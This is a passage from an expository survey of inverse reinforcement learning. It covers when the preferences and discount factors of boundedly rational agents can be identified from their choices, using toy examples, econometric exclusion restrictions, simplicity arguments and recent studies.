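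A hyperbolic agent's best policy can be impossible to identify from its behaviour even if nothing changes, and *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* concludes that this is generally the case. In the gym example, suppose the observer knows that the agent is naive, uses softmax choice and has the weights 1/(1 + t). The observer can infer from its choices that, compared with doing nothing, buying is worth 1 to the agent at the start and exercising is worth −1 later. The original rewards of −1 for buying a membership, −16 for exercising and 30 for the benefits fit these values. Rewards of 1, −1 and 0 also fit, because an agent with those rewards never plans to exercise and values buying at just 1. By the agent's own weights at the start, the best plan is to buy and exercise under the original rewards, but to buy and stay at home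 under the alternative ones.

With exponential discounting, an observer could calculate the value of exercising after the purchase from what exercise adds to the full plan at the start, or the reverse. The first is −16 + 30γ, and the second is the same sum multiplied by γ. Under hyperbolic weights, exercise is worth −16 + 30/2 after the purchase but adds −16/2 + 30/3 to the plan at the start, and one sum doesn't determine the other. The problem is still partly open for resolute agents, since nobody has yet characterised exactly which rewards are consistent with their behaviour.

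A helper can partly avoid this problem by changing the agent's options. If both items are at one door, the agent compares them within one situation instead of across two, and even a greedy agent does that correctly. The helper could also assume that the reward depends on the item and not the place, which rules out the cold room. Behaviour at the two doors can't support that assumption, so the helper needs another basis for it.

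### Changing only the later payoff

Before correcting for an agent's short-sightedness, an observer has to measure it. The econometricians' version of the problem is that choice data don't identify the discount factor. John Rust proved this in 1994, and Thierry Magnac and David Thesmar gave a more general proof in 2002. With softmax choice at a temperature of 1, the log-odds of an action a against a reference action in some situation are

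(difference in immediate reward) + γ × (difference in expected future value).

Whatever γ the observer picks, the unknown immediate rewards can make up the difference.

The remedy is to find something that changes future value without changing the immediate rewards. Economists call the assumption that the immediate rewards stay the same an *exclusion restriction*. If it holds, subtracting the log-odds before the change from the log-odds after it cancels the immediate rewards and leaves only γ times the change in future value.

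In the doors example, suppose the agent can also walk away from the second door and receive 0. A softmax agent's expected value at that door is then minus the logarithm of its probability of walking away, so the observer can calculate the change in future value from the agent's behaviour there. When the later item rises from 3 to 6, as before, the probability of walking away falls from 4.7 to 0.25 per cent, so the second door has gained 2.95 in value.

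| Agent | Waits at first door, item worth 3 | Waits at first door, item worth 6 | Rise in log-odds | Rise divided by 2.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 12% | 12% | 0 | 0 |
| Impatient, γ = 0.5 | 38% | 73% | 1.48 | 0.5 |
| Patient, γ = 0.9 | 68% | 97% | 2.66 | 0.9 |

The last column recovers the discount factor. The cold room doesn't affect the calculation, because it lowers the second door's value by the same amount before and after the change. For the same reason, the test can't detect the cold. If the test shows that the agent is greedy, the observer still doesn't know whether the second door is a good place to be.

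Researchers have to find such changes outside the laboratory. Abbring and Daljord describe a study of American drug insurance in which patients paid 25 per cent of their drug costs while their spending for the year was between $275 and $2,510, and the full cost from there to $5,726. Within the first range, patients pay the same share of a prescription's cost whatever their running total. A myopic patient cuts back only after passing $2,510, whereas a forward-looking patient who is close to that threshold late in the year cuts back before reaching it. Another study used petrol stations' reward points. If points don't affect the immediate value of a tank of petrol, a customer who buys more often as a reward gets closer must be taking the reward into account.

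Abbring and Daljord also give a worked model of women's decisions to work, with three levels of experience. Working has an immediate value of −0.5 for novices and learners, and 0.5 for seasoned workers. Learners have more reason to work than novices, because they can reach the top level in one more step and can lose experience if they stay at home. Novices work 44 per cent of the time and learners 56 per cent. Given the odds of gaining and losing experience, only a discount factor of 0.80 explains this gap, and that is the value they used to generate the choices.

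Abbring and Daljord's main result is that a single restriction doesn't always determine a unique discount factor. In one of their examples, 0.34 and 0.95 both fit. The discount factor affects both the future value of an option and the weight the agent gives it, so the same response can come from an agent that cares little about a large change in the future or one that cares a lot about a small change. Abbring and Daljord also prove that if choices respond, or what follows them varies enough, the discount factors that fit are isolated points, with only finitely many below any given limit less than 1.

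Only one discount factor fits the behaviour in problems where stopping wipes out the past, as replacing an engine resets its mileage. Rust's bus problem would qualify if running costs were equal at two different mileages, though Abbring and Daljord consider that assumption questionable. In some other problems, every discount factor leads to the same decisions. For example, a firm that can enter and leave a market for free has no reason to look ahead.

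Combining restrictions can in principle identify the discount factor. In another of Abbring and Daljord's examples, one restriction allows values of 0.17 and 0.90 and another allows 0.07 and 0.90, so only the true value, 0.90, satisfies both. But when they added sampling error to the choices, the solutions moved to 0.25 and 0.68 for one restriction and 0.16 and 0.91 for the other. An analyst looking for the value on which the restrictions most nearly agree would probably choose one around 0.2 and mistake a patient agent for a short-sighted one. Abbring and Daljord recommend reporting the whole set of values that fit.

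Sometimes the restriction visibly fails because no discount factor from 0 up to 1 fits the data. But it can also fit the data and still be false, so the analyst has to defend the restriction on other grounds. The method also requires a known distribution for the random shocks. Abbring and Daljord report that without one, every discount factor is possible again.

### Making the future easier to see

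Abbring and Daljord assume that agents forecast correctly. If the patient agent with the blurred view faces the change at the two doors, it gives the item's extra value an average weight of 1/2, and its response looks much like that of an agent with γ = 0.5. So an exclusion restriction can measure how strongly an agent responds to the future, but it can't show whether a weak response comes from impatience or poor foresight.

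To investigate further, the observer can keep the rewards and delays fixed and make the forecast easier, for example by putting a window in the first door. On Gabaix and Laibson's account, the patient agent's weight on the later item should rise towards 1. An impatient agent that already knew what was behind the second door should respond as before. A greedy agent should ignore the window, since its procedure doesn't use forecasts.

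Gabaix and Laibson collect evidence that people become more patient when the future is easier to think about. People value delayed rewards more when prompted to picture the time the rewards will arrive. In one experiment, people who had an hour to think before dividing an unpleasant task between now and later chose more patiently than people who decided at once. A programme that explained to older workers what they would gain by delaying their Social Security claims raised the share in work a year later by four percentage points. People also look more impatient when they decide while holding something else in mind, and a person's patience in one area of life only weakly predicts their patience in another. Blanchard and Hayden's monkeys, which were impatient in the standard test but patient when foraging, fit the same pattern.

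Much of this evidence has other explanations. A distracted person may have less self-control as well as a worse forecast. The older workers may have been impatient all along and still responded to news that their benefit was larger than they expected, as anyone with a discount factor above zero would. The findings make it hard to believe that measured impatience is a fixed taste, but they don't show how much of it would disappear if people had perfect foresight.

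A sharper test uses the mean μ, the average value for a kind of event. A blurred forecast moves towards μ, which need not be zero. With μ = 1, k = 0.1 and a delay of ten steps, the estimate of a reward worth 3 falls to 2, as it might under ordinary discounting, but the estimate of a reward worth 0.5 rises to 0.75. An agent that merely discounts the future would never value a mildly pleasant event more for being further away, so this pattern would be good evidence of limited foresight. Gabaix and Laibson expect averages close to zero to be common, partly because good and bad events are both frequent, and in those cases the test has little to detect.

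## Would more data or a preference for simple explanations reveal the true preferences?

More data can reveal an agent's preferences if the observer already knows how the agent plans. If the observer doesn't know this, no amount of behaviour can separate the agent's planning from its preferences. Preferring the simplest explanation doesn't help, because some absurd explanations are about as simple as any that fit the behaviour. The observer has to add assumptions about how the agent plans, and some wrong assumptions do far more damage than others.

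### What new environments can settle

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, point out that several reward functions often fit even unlimited data equally well. Part of this ambiguity is harmless. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, consider agents that act forever and get a reward for each situation they arrive in. Multiplying all the rewards by a positive number, or adding the same constant to each, does not change what such an agent would do in any environment. Amin and Singh compare this to counting in cents instead of dollars, and call it *representational unidentifiability*. The term also covers the possibility that the agent values everything equally, since such an agent might do anything.

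Amin and Singh call the rest *experimental unidentifiability*, which comes from watching the agent in too few environments. Suppose an agent in a maze always takes the shortest path to one square, x. It may value only x, or it may also value another square, y, a little, and pass through it whenever doing so doesn't lengthen the path. Moving the walls can settle this. In one of their mazes, the agent goes to y if x is at least 11 steps away and y at most 4, which shows how the two values compare.

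An experimenter who could build any environment would need few of them to work out the agent's preferences. The experimenter first lets the agent choose between staying in one situation for good and moving to another for good. A single environment can pose this choice for many pairs at once, so each experiment halves the number of candidates for the best situation, and the same procedure finds the worst. The agent then chooses between staying where it is and a gamble between the best and the worst, while the experimenter adjusts the odds until the agent is indifferent. The number of experiments grows as log(d/ε), where d is the number of situations and ε is the permitted error.

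Suppose, for the two items from the doors, that the worst outcome is getting nothing, worth 0, and the best is the later item, worth 3. The agent can take the early item, worth 2, for certain, or a gamble that gives it either the later item or nothing. It refuses the gamble when the chance of getting the later item is 1/2, accepts at 3/4, refuses at 5/8 and accepts at 11/16. After these four choices, the observer knows that the early item is worth between 62.5 and 68.75 per cent as much as the later one, a range that contains the true figure of two thirds.

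Amin and Singh assume a perfect planner, but these tests would work on a greedy agent too. Each option leads in one step to a situation that lasts forever, so whatever is better at the next step is also better in the long run. For the same reason, the tests can't reveal how far ahead the agent looks.

Experimenters can't build every environment, so Amin and Singh also give a method for choosing, from a limited set, the environment expected to rule out the most remaining rewards. They tried it on simulated mazes of 100 squares, with one square worth 10, five worth 1 and the rest worth nothing. The best estimate from a single maze was off by more than 5 on at least one square, and choosing a series of mazes removed much of that error.

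None of this helps the observer if the planner also makes errors in the tests. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* describes overconfident agents, which overestimate the probability of an action's most likely result. If such an agent treats a chance of 5/8 as 3/4, it accepts the gamble it should have refused, and the observer concludes that the early item is worth less than 62.5 per cent of the later one. Further gambles would only give a more precise estimate of the same wrong value. False beliefs cause a similar problem. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, imagines a delivery drone whose map mislabels a highway as the destination, so it sets a pizza down in traffic. A drone with a correct map and a preference for leaving pizzas on highways would do the same.

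### Any reward fits any policy

Armstrong and Mindermann's first theorem is that for any policy π and any reward function R, some planner p satisfies p(R) = π. To prove it, let p be the planner that returns π for every reward function. More data can't weaken this result, because behaviour can reveal at most π.

Requiring the agent to plan in the same way in similar environments isn't enough to reveal its true preferences, as *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* explains. An agent that maximises a reward r behaves exactly like one that minimises −r in every environment. A learner that chose the second interpretation would infer the reward −r, which favours the worst possible behaviour.

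Armstrong and Mindermann then use *regret*, the amount by which a policy falls short of the best policy for a given reward, to measure how much harm the ambiguity could do. If every reward remains possible, any policy a helper chooses has at least half the maximal regret under some reward, a result they take from earlier work by Everitt and colleagues.

To see why, let M be the largest regret any policy can have under any reward, and let R be a reward under which some policy has regret M. Then M is the gap between the best and worst totals under R, and the helper's total lies somewhere between them. The helper's regret under R is the distance from its total to the best one. Under −R the best and worst swap places, so its regret is the distance from its total under R to the worst one. The two distances add up to M, so at least one is M/2 or more.

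Suppose the household robot must choose between the two items behind one door, and each could be worth anything from −3 to 3. If it hands over the early item, its owner could be as much as 6 worse off than with the other item. If it tosses a coin, the expected loss is at most 3. As long as every planner remains possible, even a robot that has watched its owner for years can't guarantee a smaller expected loss than that. This is a worst-case result, so it doesn't rule out some rewards being much more likely than others.

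### Why brevity doesn't pick out the true pair

Scientists often prefer simple theories, so the observer might prefer the simplest decomposition. A standard measure of simplicity is *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given object. This measure is useful for learning a policy. Suppose an agent chooses between pairs drawn from 1,000 items. A full table of its choices has 499,500 entries, but a list of 1,000 values and an instruction to take the higher one reproduce the whole table. An observer who finds this short program after seeing some of the choices can predict the rest. But a list of the same values with their signs reversed, and an instruction to take the lower one, is just as short and predicts the same choices.

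Armstrong and Mindermann generalise the point by giving three degenerate decompositions of any policy. The table below shows them for the greedy agent at the first door, with the reversed form of its true decomposition in the last row.

| Decomposition | Planner | Reward | At the first door |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indifferent | Returns the observed policy whatever the reward | 0 everywhere | Takes the early item regardless |
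| Greedy | Picks the highest immediate reward | 1 for the observed action, 0 for others | 1 against 0 |
| Anti-greedy | Picks the lowest immediate reward | −1 for the observed action, 0 for others | −1 against 0 |
| Reversed original | Picks the lowest immediate reward | −2 for the early item, −3 for the later one, 0 for waiting | −2 against 0 |

The greedy decomposition uses the indicator reward and works for any agent that picks one action in each situation, however far ahead the agent looks. So a greedy agent can be read as a perfect planner, and vice versa.

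The proof that these decompositions are short compares the length of each with K, the length of the shortest program for the policy. The indifferent decomposition adds to that program an instruction to ignore the reward, and sets the reward to 0. The greedy one adds a definition of greedy choice and an instruction to give a reward of 1 to whatever the policy does. The anti-greedy one needs two more minus signs. These additions are the same for every agent, so each decomposition has a length of at most K plus a constant. No decomposition can be shorter than K by more than a constant, because a fixed-length program can recover the policy from any decomposition by applying the planner to the reward. The degenerate decompositions are therefore within a constant of the shortest possible length.

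Reversing the true decomposition (p, R) adds even less complexity. Define −p as the planner that flips the sign of its reward and then does what p would do, so that (−p)(R) = p(−R). Then (−p)(−R) = p(R) = π, so the reversed pair (−p, −R) also produces π, and describing it takes only two more minus signs than describing the true pair.

These results are proved, but only up to a constant whose size depends on the programming language. Even a ten-bit difference matters, because an observer who halves an explanation's probability for every extra bit would consider the longer decomposition about 1,000 times less likely. Which decomposition is longer can depend on the language. One language may have a built-in command for picking the highest value and another for picking the lowest, and they would favour opposite readings. Someone could also design a language in which the true decomposition is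 a single symbol. Anyone who calls the constant small is therefore judging which languages are reasonable. Rohin Shah makes a related reservation in his preface to Armstrong's post *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever…*. The proof is specific to Kolmogorov complexity, and Shah considers it only suggestive about the other complexity penalties that machine-learning researchers use.

Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, semi-formally, that a person's true decomposition is *more* complex than the degenerate ones. It determines everything the person does and how far each choice falls short of their own values, while the degenerate decompositions contain no information about biases. This is plausible, but they need to show that the true decomposition is more complex than the shortest program for the policy, not just that it is complex.

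The usual rules for adding program lengths imply that the difference is, up to a constant, the length of the shortest instruction that extracts the true decomposition from the policy's shortest program. For the agent with 1,000 items, this instruction is short because it only has to point to the list of values already in the program. For a person, the shortest program might be something like a simulation of a brain, and nobody knows how long the instruction for finding the person's values in it would be. In either case, the difference can't fall below zero by more than a constant, so the true decomposition can at best roughly tie.

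### Does the argument prove too much?

The laws of physics are complex too, and anyone can invent a rival theory that makes the same predictions. If these facts undermined a preference for simple explanations, they would seem to undermine physics as well. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* considers a rival to general relativity that no data could distinguish from it. The rival may be less likely before any data are seen, but physicists would lose nothing by using it, because its predictions are identical.

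A value learner, by contrast, infers a planner and a reward, discards the planner because it contains the agent's mistakes, and gives the reward to a better planner. The reversed decomposition has one minus sign in the planner and another in the reward. These cancel when the planner and reward are used together, so a robot that used both would always predict its owner correctly. Once the robot discards the planner, only the reward's minus sign is left, and the robot pursues whatever its owner most wants to avoid. The theorem is therefore no objection to physics or to using simplicity to predict behaviour.

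Another objection is that the simplest model of an agent may contain no planner and no reward, which makes it odd to ask which pair is simplest. Armstrong's example supports this. An agent is programmed only to press button A, and to switch between A and button B each time an outsider presses a third button, X. The agent may value A, in which case X works like brain surgery that forces it to act against its values. It may value B, in which case X frees it from an irksome obligation. Or X may change which button it enjoys. A commenter on the post concluded that if an agent wasn't built from a planner and a reward, no decomposition of it is true, though some are more useful than others.

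For such an agent, that seems right. The agent with 1,000 items is different, because its shortest program contains a list of numbers and a rule for comparing them. The observer could search for the shortest program and then check whether it has these two parts. But finding them wouldn't show that the numbers are what the agent wants more of. Labelling an agent's parts needs evidence or assumptions beyond its behaviour.

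The most practical reply is that nobody takes the absurd planners seriously. In the discussion of Armstrong's post, a commenter described picking up a knife in the kitchen and making a sandwich. On the reversed readings, the commenter wanted to be stabbed and failed. One such example seems enough to discard them. Armstrong answered that it's easy to reject any particular reward, but a vast number of wrong ones remain, many of them simpler than the right one. Another commenter proposed requiring a simple reward that the agent pursues effectively, then noticed that this tends to pick out means rather than ends. Money is an example, since people pursue it effectively but mostly want it for other things.

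People infer one another's goals fairly well. Participants in the discussion of *Future directions for ambitious value learning* suggest that people start from a strong assumption that others are pursuing what they want, or that they use their own brains to simulate other people, whose brains are similar. One participant notes that people have more trouble with someone whose mind works in an unusual way.

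Limiting the planners to plausible ones rules out the degenerate decompositions, but an observer who assumes a plausible planner can still get the preferences badly wrong. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* describes a student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline anyway. The likely cause is that people underestimate how long tasks take. An observer who instead assumed hyperbolic discounting, also a plausible bias, might infer that the student enjoys long nights of writing. A machine designed to help the student could then delete the draft so that the student could enjoy writing it again.

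The readings of the two doors are also all believable. But under any of them, an environment with both items behind one door reveals which item the agent prefers, though not how much a step of delay should count for a greedy agent.

### Normative assumptions

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the observer needs what they call *normative assumptions*. The post *Normative assumptions* defines these as assumptions that distinguish between two decompositions of the same policy. No observation of the agent can support such an assumption, because both decompositions predict the same observations. The post therefore treats these assumptions as part of the definition of a person's reward, not as a way to discover a reward that exists independently of them.

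Its main example is the assumption that people's expressions of regret are accurate. Suppose someone has an equal chance of receiving a sword or an iPhone, and says they are happy if they get the sword and unhappy if they get the phone. The assumption implies that this person prefers the sword. It still allows a strange reading in which the person prefers the sword, wants to lie about it, and fails completely.

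Further observation can then make the strange reading less likely. Suppose the person also does things that make them more likely to receive the sword. A planner that is competent at getting gifts but hopeless at talking about them takes longer to describe than one that is competent at both. So a preference for simplicity starts to help once a normative assumption has fixed which gift the person wants. But people thank their relatives warmly for presents they dislike, so the assumption needs an account of when expressions of regret are sincere. If that account is complicated, it brings back the difficulty of separating values from biases.

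A second post, also called *Normative assumptions*, discusses a behaviour that almost everyone accepts is a bias, in which people offer more for a product after hearing an irrelevant high number. Now suppose that the seller compliments some buyers and insults others, and that the complimented buyers offer more. If the exchange were broadcast to the world, most people would call the buyers' reaction perfectly rational, and the post places the reaction to a private insult somewhere between this case and the first. Distinguishing these cases requires a judgement about which circumstances matter to people. Price data can't provide that judgement, because somebody might simply enjoy paying more after hearing a large number.

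In the two-door example, an observer might assume that the agent's complaints are sincere. If the agent takes the 2, sees what was behind the second door and says it should have waited, then under this assumption its complaint is evidence against the reading in which the later item is worth only 1 to it.

*On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* considers two other assumptions that exclude the reversed reading. One is that the agent is close to optimal. The other is that the observer already knows what the agent wants in some tasks and can study how it plans in those before turning to tasks where its preferences are unknown.

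### A limit on how badly the agent does

An observer can assume that an agent does fairly well by its own values without assuming how it plans. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026), the observer sets a limit ε in advance and finds, for each agent, all the rewards under which the agent's behaviour falls short of the best by at most ε. These rewards form the agent's *feasible reward set*, and the observer keeps only the rewards that are in every agent's set. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Experts* (2024) had already found that imperfect agents can shrink the set considerably, but it needed an optimal agent among them. The 2026 paper guarantees that the observer can recover the set an optimal agent would have given, even without observing one, provided either that some agent comes close to optimal behaviour or that the agents together cover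 enough of the environment.

The greedy agent values the early item at 2, waiting at 0 and the later item at 3, with a discount factor of 0.9. Suppose an observer knows all of these except the value of the later item, v. The agent takes the early item at the first door, but takes the later item when both are behind one door. If the observer assumes perfect planning, the first choice implies that 0.9v is at most 2, and the second that v is at least 2. The observer therefore concludes that v is between 2 and 2.22, a narrow range that excludes the true value of 3.

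With ε = 0.7, the first choice requires only that 0.9v be at most 2.7, and the second that v be at least 1.3. The range is now 1.3 to 3, which is much wider but contains the true value. A second agent with the same values can narrow it. If that agent waits at the first door and falls short by at most 0.2, then 0.9v is at least 1.8, and v lies between 2 and 3. After watching both agents, the robot can safely hand over the later item without a full account of how either of them plans.

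The limit also rules out the reversed reading. If the items were worth −2 and −3, taking the later one from the shared door would leave the agent 1 worse off, which is more than 0.7.

But ε is itself a normative assumption. The greedy agent's true shortfall at the first door is 0.7, so an observer who set ε at 0.5 would exclude the true value. The agent's behaviour can't reveal the right setting, because the shortfall depends on the values the observer is trying to find. An ε large enough to cover every agent's shortfall would leave a range too wide to be useful.

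### Wrong about noise, wrong about foresight

Most inference programs assume softmax choice at a particular temperature, but observers rarely know the right one. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) notes that the choice probabilities depend only on the reward divided by the temperature, so an observer can't separate the two using choices alone. An observer who assumes twice the true temperature infers a reward twice as large as the true one.

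With both items behind one door and a temperature of 1, the greedy softmax agent takes the later item 73 per cent of the time. An observer who assumes a temperature of 2 infers that the items differ in value by 2, when they differ by 1. Every other difference doubles too, so the ranking of plans stays the same. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) states the general result that the inferred reward ranks all policies correctly however wrong the assumed temperature is, provided the rest of the softmax model is right. By contrast, *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) found that a model of perfectly optimal choice is not robust to any departure from its assumptions.

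*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reaches the same conclusion for a program that watches an expert in several environments and then uses the learned reward in new ones. If the expert is twice as consistent as the program assumes, the program learns a reward twice as large. This holds only if the larger reward is within the program's built-in size limit. It also doesn't apply to experts who never vary their choices, because the program uses how often the expert picks the worse of two options to learn how much they differ in value.

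The scale of the estimated values can still matter. Suppose the later item is better by 1, but fetching it instead of the early one has a side effect that the owner dislikes by 1.5, which the robot knows from another source. The robot should leave the later item alone, but with the doubled estimate of 2, it would fetch it. *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) assumes a known temperature and warns that a wrong one may harm both the learned reward and its use elsewhere. It also warns that data from different experts or institutions may have different temperatures. Pooling such data stretches some values more than others, so no single rescaling can correct the result.

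An error about foresight is much worse, even with ordinary rewards and the right temperature. At the first door, an observer might mistake the greedy softmax agent for a planner with a discount factor of 0.9. If the observer sets the value of the early item at 2 and of waiting at 0, it concludes that the later item is worth 0. When both items are behind one door, a robot acting on these values hands over the early item, although its owner prefers the later one. Rescaling the values doesn't help, because they are in the wrong order. If the observer can choose any temperature, its estimate of the later item's value rises but never exceeds 2.22.

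More choices at the first door would make the observer surer of the wrong answer. Choices at the shared door would at least reveal a problem with the model, since the observer expects the agent to take the later item about 12 per cent of the time and it does so 73 per cent of the time. The observer would then have to change the model, and could fit the choices at both doors exactly either by dropping the assumption of foresight or by keeping it and adding a dislike of 2.7 for the step between the doors.

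## How well does it work to estimate preferences and planning limits together?

An observer can estimate an agent's preferences and its planning limits from the same choices. In simulations, this works if the observer's candidate planners include the true one and the situations vary enough to tell the candidates apart. Studies of people and language models have found that allowing for planning limits improves predictions of behaviour, but they offer much less evidence that it improves estimates of preferences.

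### Fitting a planner and a reward at once

The impossibility theorem shows that an observer cannot recover both the planner and the reward without assumptions, so the observer first restricts both. The planner must come from a family with a few adjustable settings, such as a discount factor, and the reward from a family with a few unknown values. For each combination of settings and values, the observer calculates the probability of each choice the agent made and multiplies these probabilities to get the combination's *likelihood*. The observer can report the combination with the highest likelihood. A Bayesian observer instead multiplies each likelihood by a prior probability and reports the whole spread of plausible combinations.

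The impatient softmax agent from before, with γ = 0.5 and items worth 2 and 3, waits at the first door 38 per cent of the time. Suppose an observer knows that the temperature is 1, that the early item is worth 2 and that waiting has no reward of its own, but doesn't know γ or the value v of the later item. After 100 choices, 38 of them to wait, the likelihood of any pair of γ and v is

p³⁸ · (1 − p)⁶², with p = 1/(1 + exp(2 − γv)).

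The formula contains γ and v only as a product, so all pairs with a product of about 1.5 share the highest likelihood. For example, a discount factor of 0.5 with a value of 3 fits as well as 0.9 with 1.67. Observing more choices at this door would give a more precise estimate of the product but not of either factor given the product, and a Bayesian observer's conclusion about how to split it would come entirely from the prior.

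Choices in other situations can distinguish between explanations that fit the first choice equally well. The table compares four agents that behave identically at the first door. The fourth plans with γ = 0.9 for some decisions and looks only one step ahead for the rest.

| Agent | Waits at the first door | Takes the later item when both are at one door | Waits after the later item gains 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
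| Impatient (γ = 0.5, later item worth 3) | 38% | 73% | 73% |
| Different tastes (γ = 0.9, later item worth 1.67) | 38% | 42% | 90% |
| Dislikes the step (γ = 0.9, later item worth 3, waiting costs 1.2) | 38% | 73% | 90% |
| Uneven foresight (γ = 0.9, later item worth 3, one step ahead on 53% of decisions) | 38% | 73% | 52% |

No two rows match, so an observer who considers only these four agents can identify the right one with enough choices in all three situations. This is harder if the family also contains mixtures of them. One such mixture has γ = 0.9, values the later item at 3, dislikes the step by 0.81 and looks one step ahead on 23 per cent of decisions. Its percentages match the impatient agent's in all three columns. Raising the later item by another 3 would separate the two, because the impatient agent would then wait 92 per cent of the time and the mixture 78 per cent. Each setting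 the observer adds to the family requires another informative situation to identify it.

Even when only γ and v are unknown, estimating them takes a lot of data. With 100 choices at the first door and 100 with both items at one door, the range for γ would typically still be about 0.35 to 0.65.

### Donuts, habits and learned planners

*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) describes an early program of this kind. An agent walks through a small grid of streets to find a meal at a vegetarian cafe, a noodle shop or one of two branches of a donut store. Each place gives one reward on arrival and another a step later, so donuts can be tempting up close even if the cafe is better overall. The program models agents that don't discount and agents that discount hyperbolically, who may be naive or sophisticated. Agents can also vary in how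 randomly they choose and hold false beliefs about which places are open.

In one example, the agent takes the shortest route to the cafe but goes into a donut store on the way. An agent that wanted a donut from the start would have gone to the store's other branch, which was nearer. The program infers that the agent either chooses very randomly or is naive. If it is naive, it must prefer the cafe to the donuts, but not by enough to walk past them. In another example, the agent takes a longer route to the cafe that avoids the donuts, as a sophisticated agent would. But if the noodle shop is closed and the agent may not know it, the same route also fits an agent that wanted noodles.

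Evans and colleagues also gave the program three walks by one agent, two ending at the donut store and one at the cafe. It put the probability that the agent preferred the cafe at 0.59. A version that didn't allow for time inconsistency inferred that the agent preferred donuts, and could explain the cafe visit only as noise. The 0.59 isn't far above even odds, and it rose when Evans and colleagues changed the prior to make very random choice less probable.

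The researchers then asked 120 people to rate explanations for the first two walks, after showing them earlier walks by an agent that seemed to prefer the cafe. For one walk, the highest-rated explanation was that the agent gave in to temptation, and for the other, that it avoided temptation. The program's conclusions about a familiar situation are therefore much like people's. The walkers were fictional, so the experiment doesn't show whether the program or the people would be right about real diners.

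In *Reinforcement Learning and Inverse Reinforcement Learning with System 1 and System 2*, Alexander Peysakhovich (2019) modelled an agent in which a fast, automatic system shares control with a slower one that plans. He showed that standard inference, which assumes a single rational planner, could get this agent's goals wrong and lead to help that left it worse off. A method that modelled both systems inferred the goals correctly.

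Both programs work only if someone has listed the possible biases in advance. In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Rohin Shah and colleagues tried to do without the list by training a neural network to imitate the planner. Learning the planner sometimes estimated the reward better than assuming the wrong planner did. But the network only approximates planning, and its approximation errors were much larger than the gain. They concluded that, for the foreseeable future, value learners would need some built-in knowledge of human biases. Most later work has followed that advice and fitted a few named parameters.

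### Several agents with one goal

Observers may estimate preferences and planning limits better from several agents that want the same thing but differ in foresight. Yao, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons*, give the example of doctors in intensive care who take patients off ventilators at different speeds. The doctors may share a goal and differ only in how much weight they put on immediate changes in the patient.

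Observing more agents at the first door alone wouldn't separate the later item's value from the agents' discount factors. If one agent has γ = 0.5, another has γ = 0.9 and both value the later item at 3, the observer learns only that value times discount factor is 1.5 for the first agent and 2.7 for the second. That shows which agent is more patient and by what ratio, but a value of 4 with discount factors of 0.375 and 0.675 fits equally well. Each new agent would add another unknown discount factor.

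An observer can learn more from richer environments. In Yao and colleagues' setting, the reward depends only on the situation, and the agents are softmax planners whose policies the observer knows exactly. Each additional agent adds one equation for every pair of situation and action, but only one unknown value per situation and one unknown discount factor. With enough agents, the equations outnumber the unknowns, and wrong discount factors no longer fit the agents' policies.

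Yao and colleagues tested this in three small simulated tasks, trying discount factors in steps of 0.01. With three agents, only the true discount factors allowed a reward that reproduced all the policies. With two agents, in the simplest task, every pair of discount factors they tried had a reward that reproduced both policies perfectly. About 40 per cent of those rewards did badly in new tasks, and because every fit was perfect, the observer would have had no warning.

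Their two algorithms show that what a program finds can differ from what the data determine. The first, for perfect planners, is not guaranteed to find the true discount factors, and in the simplest task it recovered only their order, with estimates of roughly 0, 0.35 and 1. The second, for softmax planners, can in principle recover both the discount factors and the reward, but in the same task its reward generalised worse, with an average error of 0.21 compared with 0.009 for the first. In practice the second algorithm accepts an approximate match to the agents' behaviour, which allows rewards that an exact match would rule out.

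The method also assumes that the agents share the same reward, and it can fail if they don't. If two doctors act differently because one worries more about a failed removal, the program will either find no reward that fits or attribute the difference to discounting.

### The horizon that predicts best

A learner that doesn't know the agent's horizon could try several and keep the one that predicts best. Xu, Doshi-Velez and Hsu (2025) studied this approach in *On the Effective Horizon of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* and found that the best horizon is usually shorter than the agent's own.

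They explain the result with a bound on how far the learner's policy falls short of the agent's, judged by the agent's true reward and discount factor. The bound is the sum of two errors. The error from estimating the reward from few choices grows as the assumed discount factor rises, while the error from planning with the wrong discount factor shrinks to zero as the assumed one approaches the true value. When data are limited, the sum can be smallest at an assumed discount factor below the true one.

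Xu and colleagues attribute the growth of the first part to overfitting, arguing that a higher discount factor makes more policies optimal for some reward. This argument is doubtful because the indicator reward makes any policy optimal at every discount factor, including zero. If the learner may use any reward, the number of available policies shouldn't change with the discount factor. Their theorem allows only one policy at a discount factor of zero, which is true for a single given reward but not across all the rewards a learner might infer.

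The experiments don't depend on that explanation. Xu and colleagues used four tasks on grids, with ten random versions of each and a true discount factor of 0.99. They fitted a reward at each of 20 candidate discount factors using 80 per cent of the agent's choices, and kept the candidate that best predicted the other 20 per cent. With both inference methods they tried, the best discount factor was below 0.99 in every task, whatever the amount of data. Policies learned with it were also closer to the agent's than those learned with the true discount factor.

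The best discount factor also changed with the amount of data, even though the agent's foresight stayed the same. It was high with very few observed choices, fell as their number grew, and then rose again. An observer who treated it as a measure of foresight would conclude that a patient agent was short-sighted, and would revise their estimate of how short-sighted just by watching for longer. Someone who wants to copy the agent should use the horizon that predicts best, but that horizon isn't an estimate of the agent's own planning horizon.

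### Pedestrians and drivers

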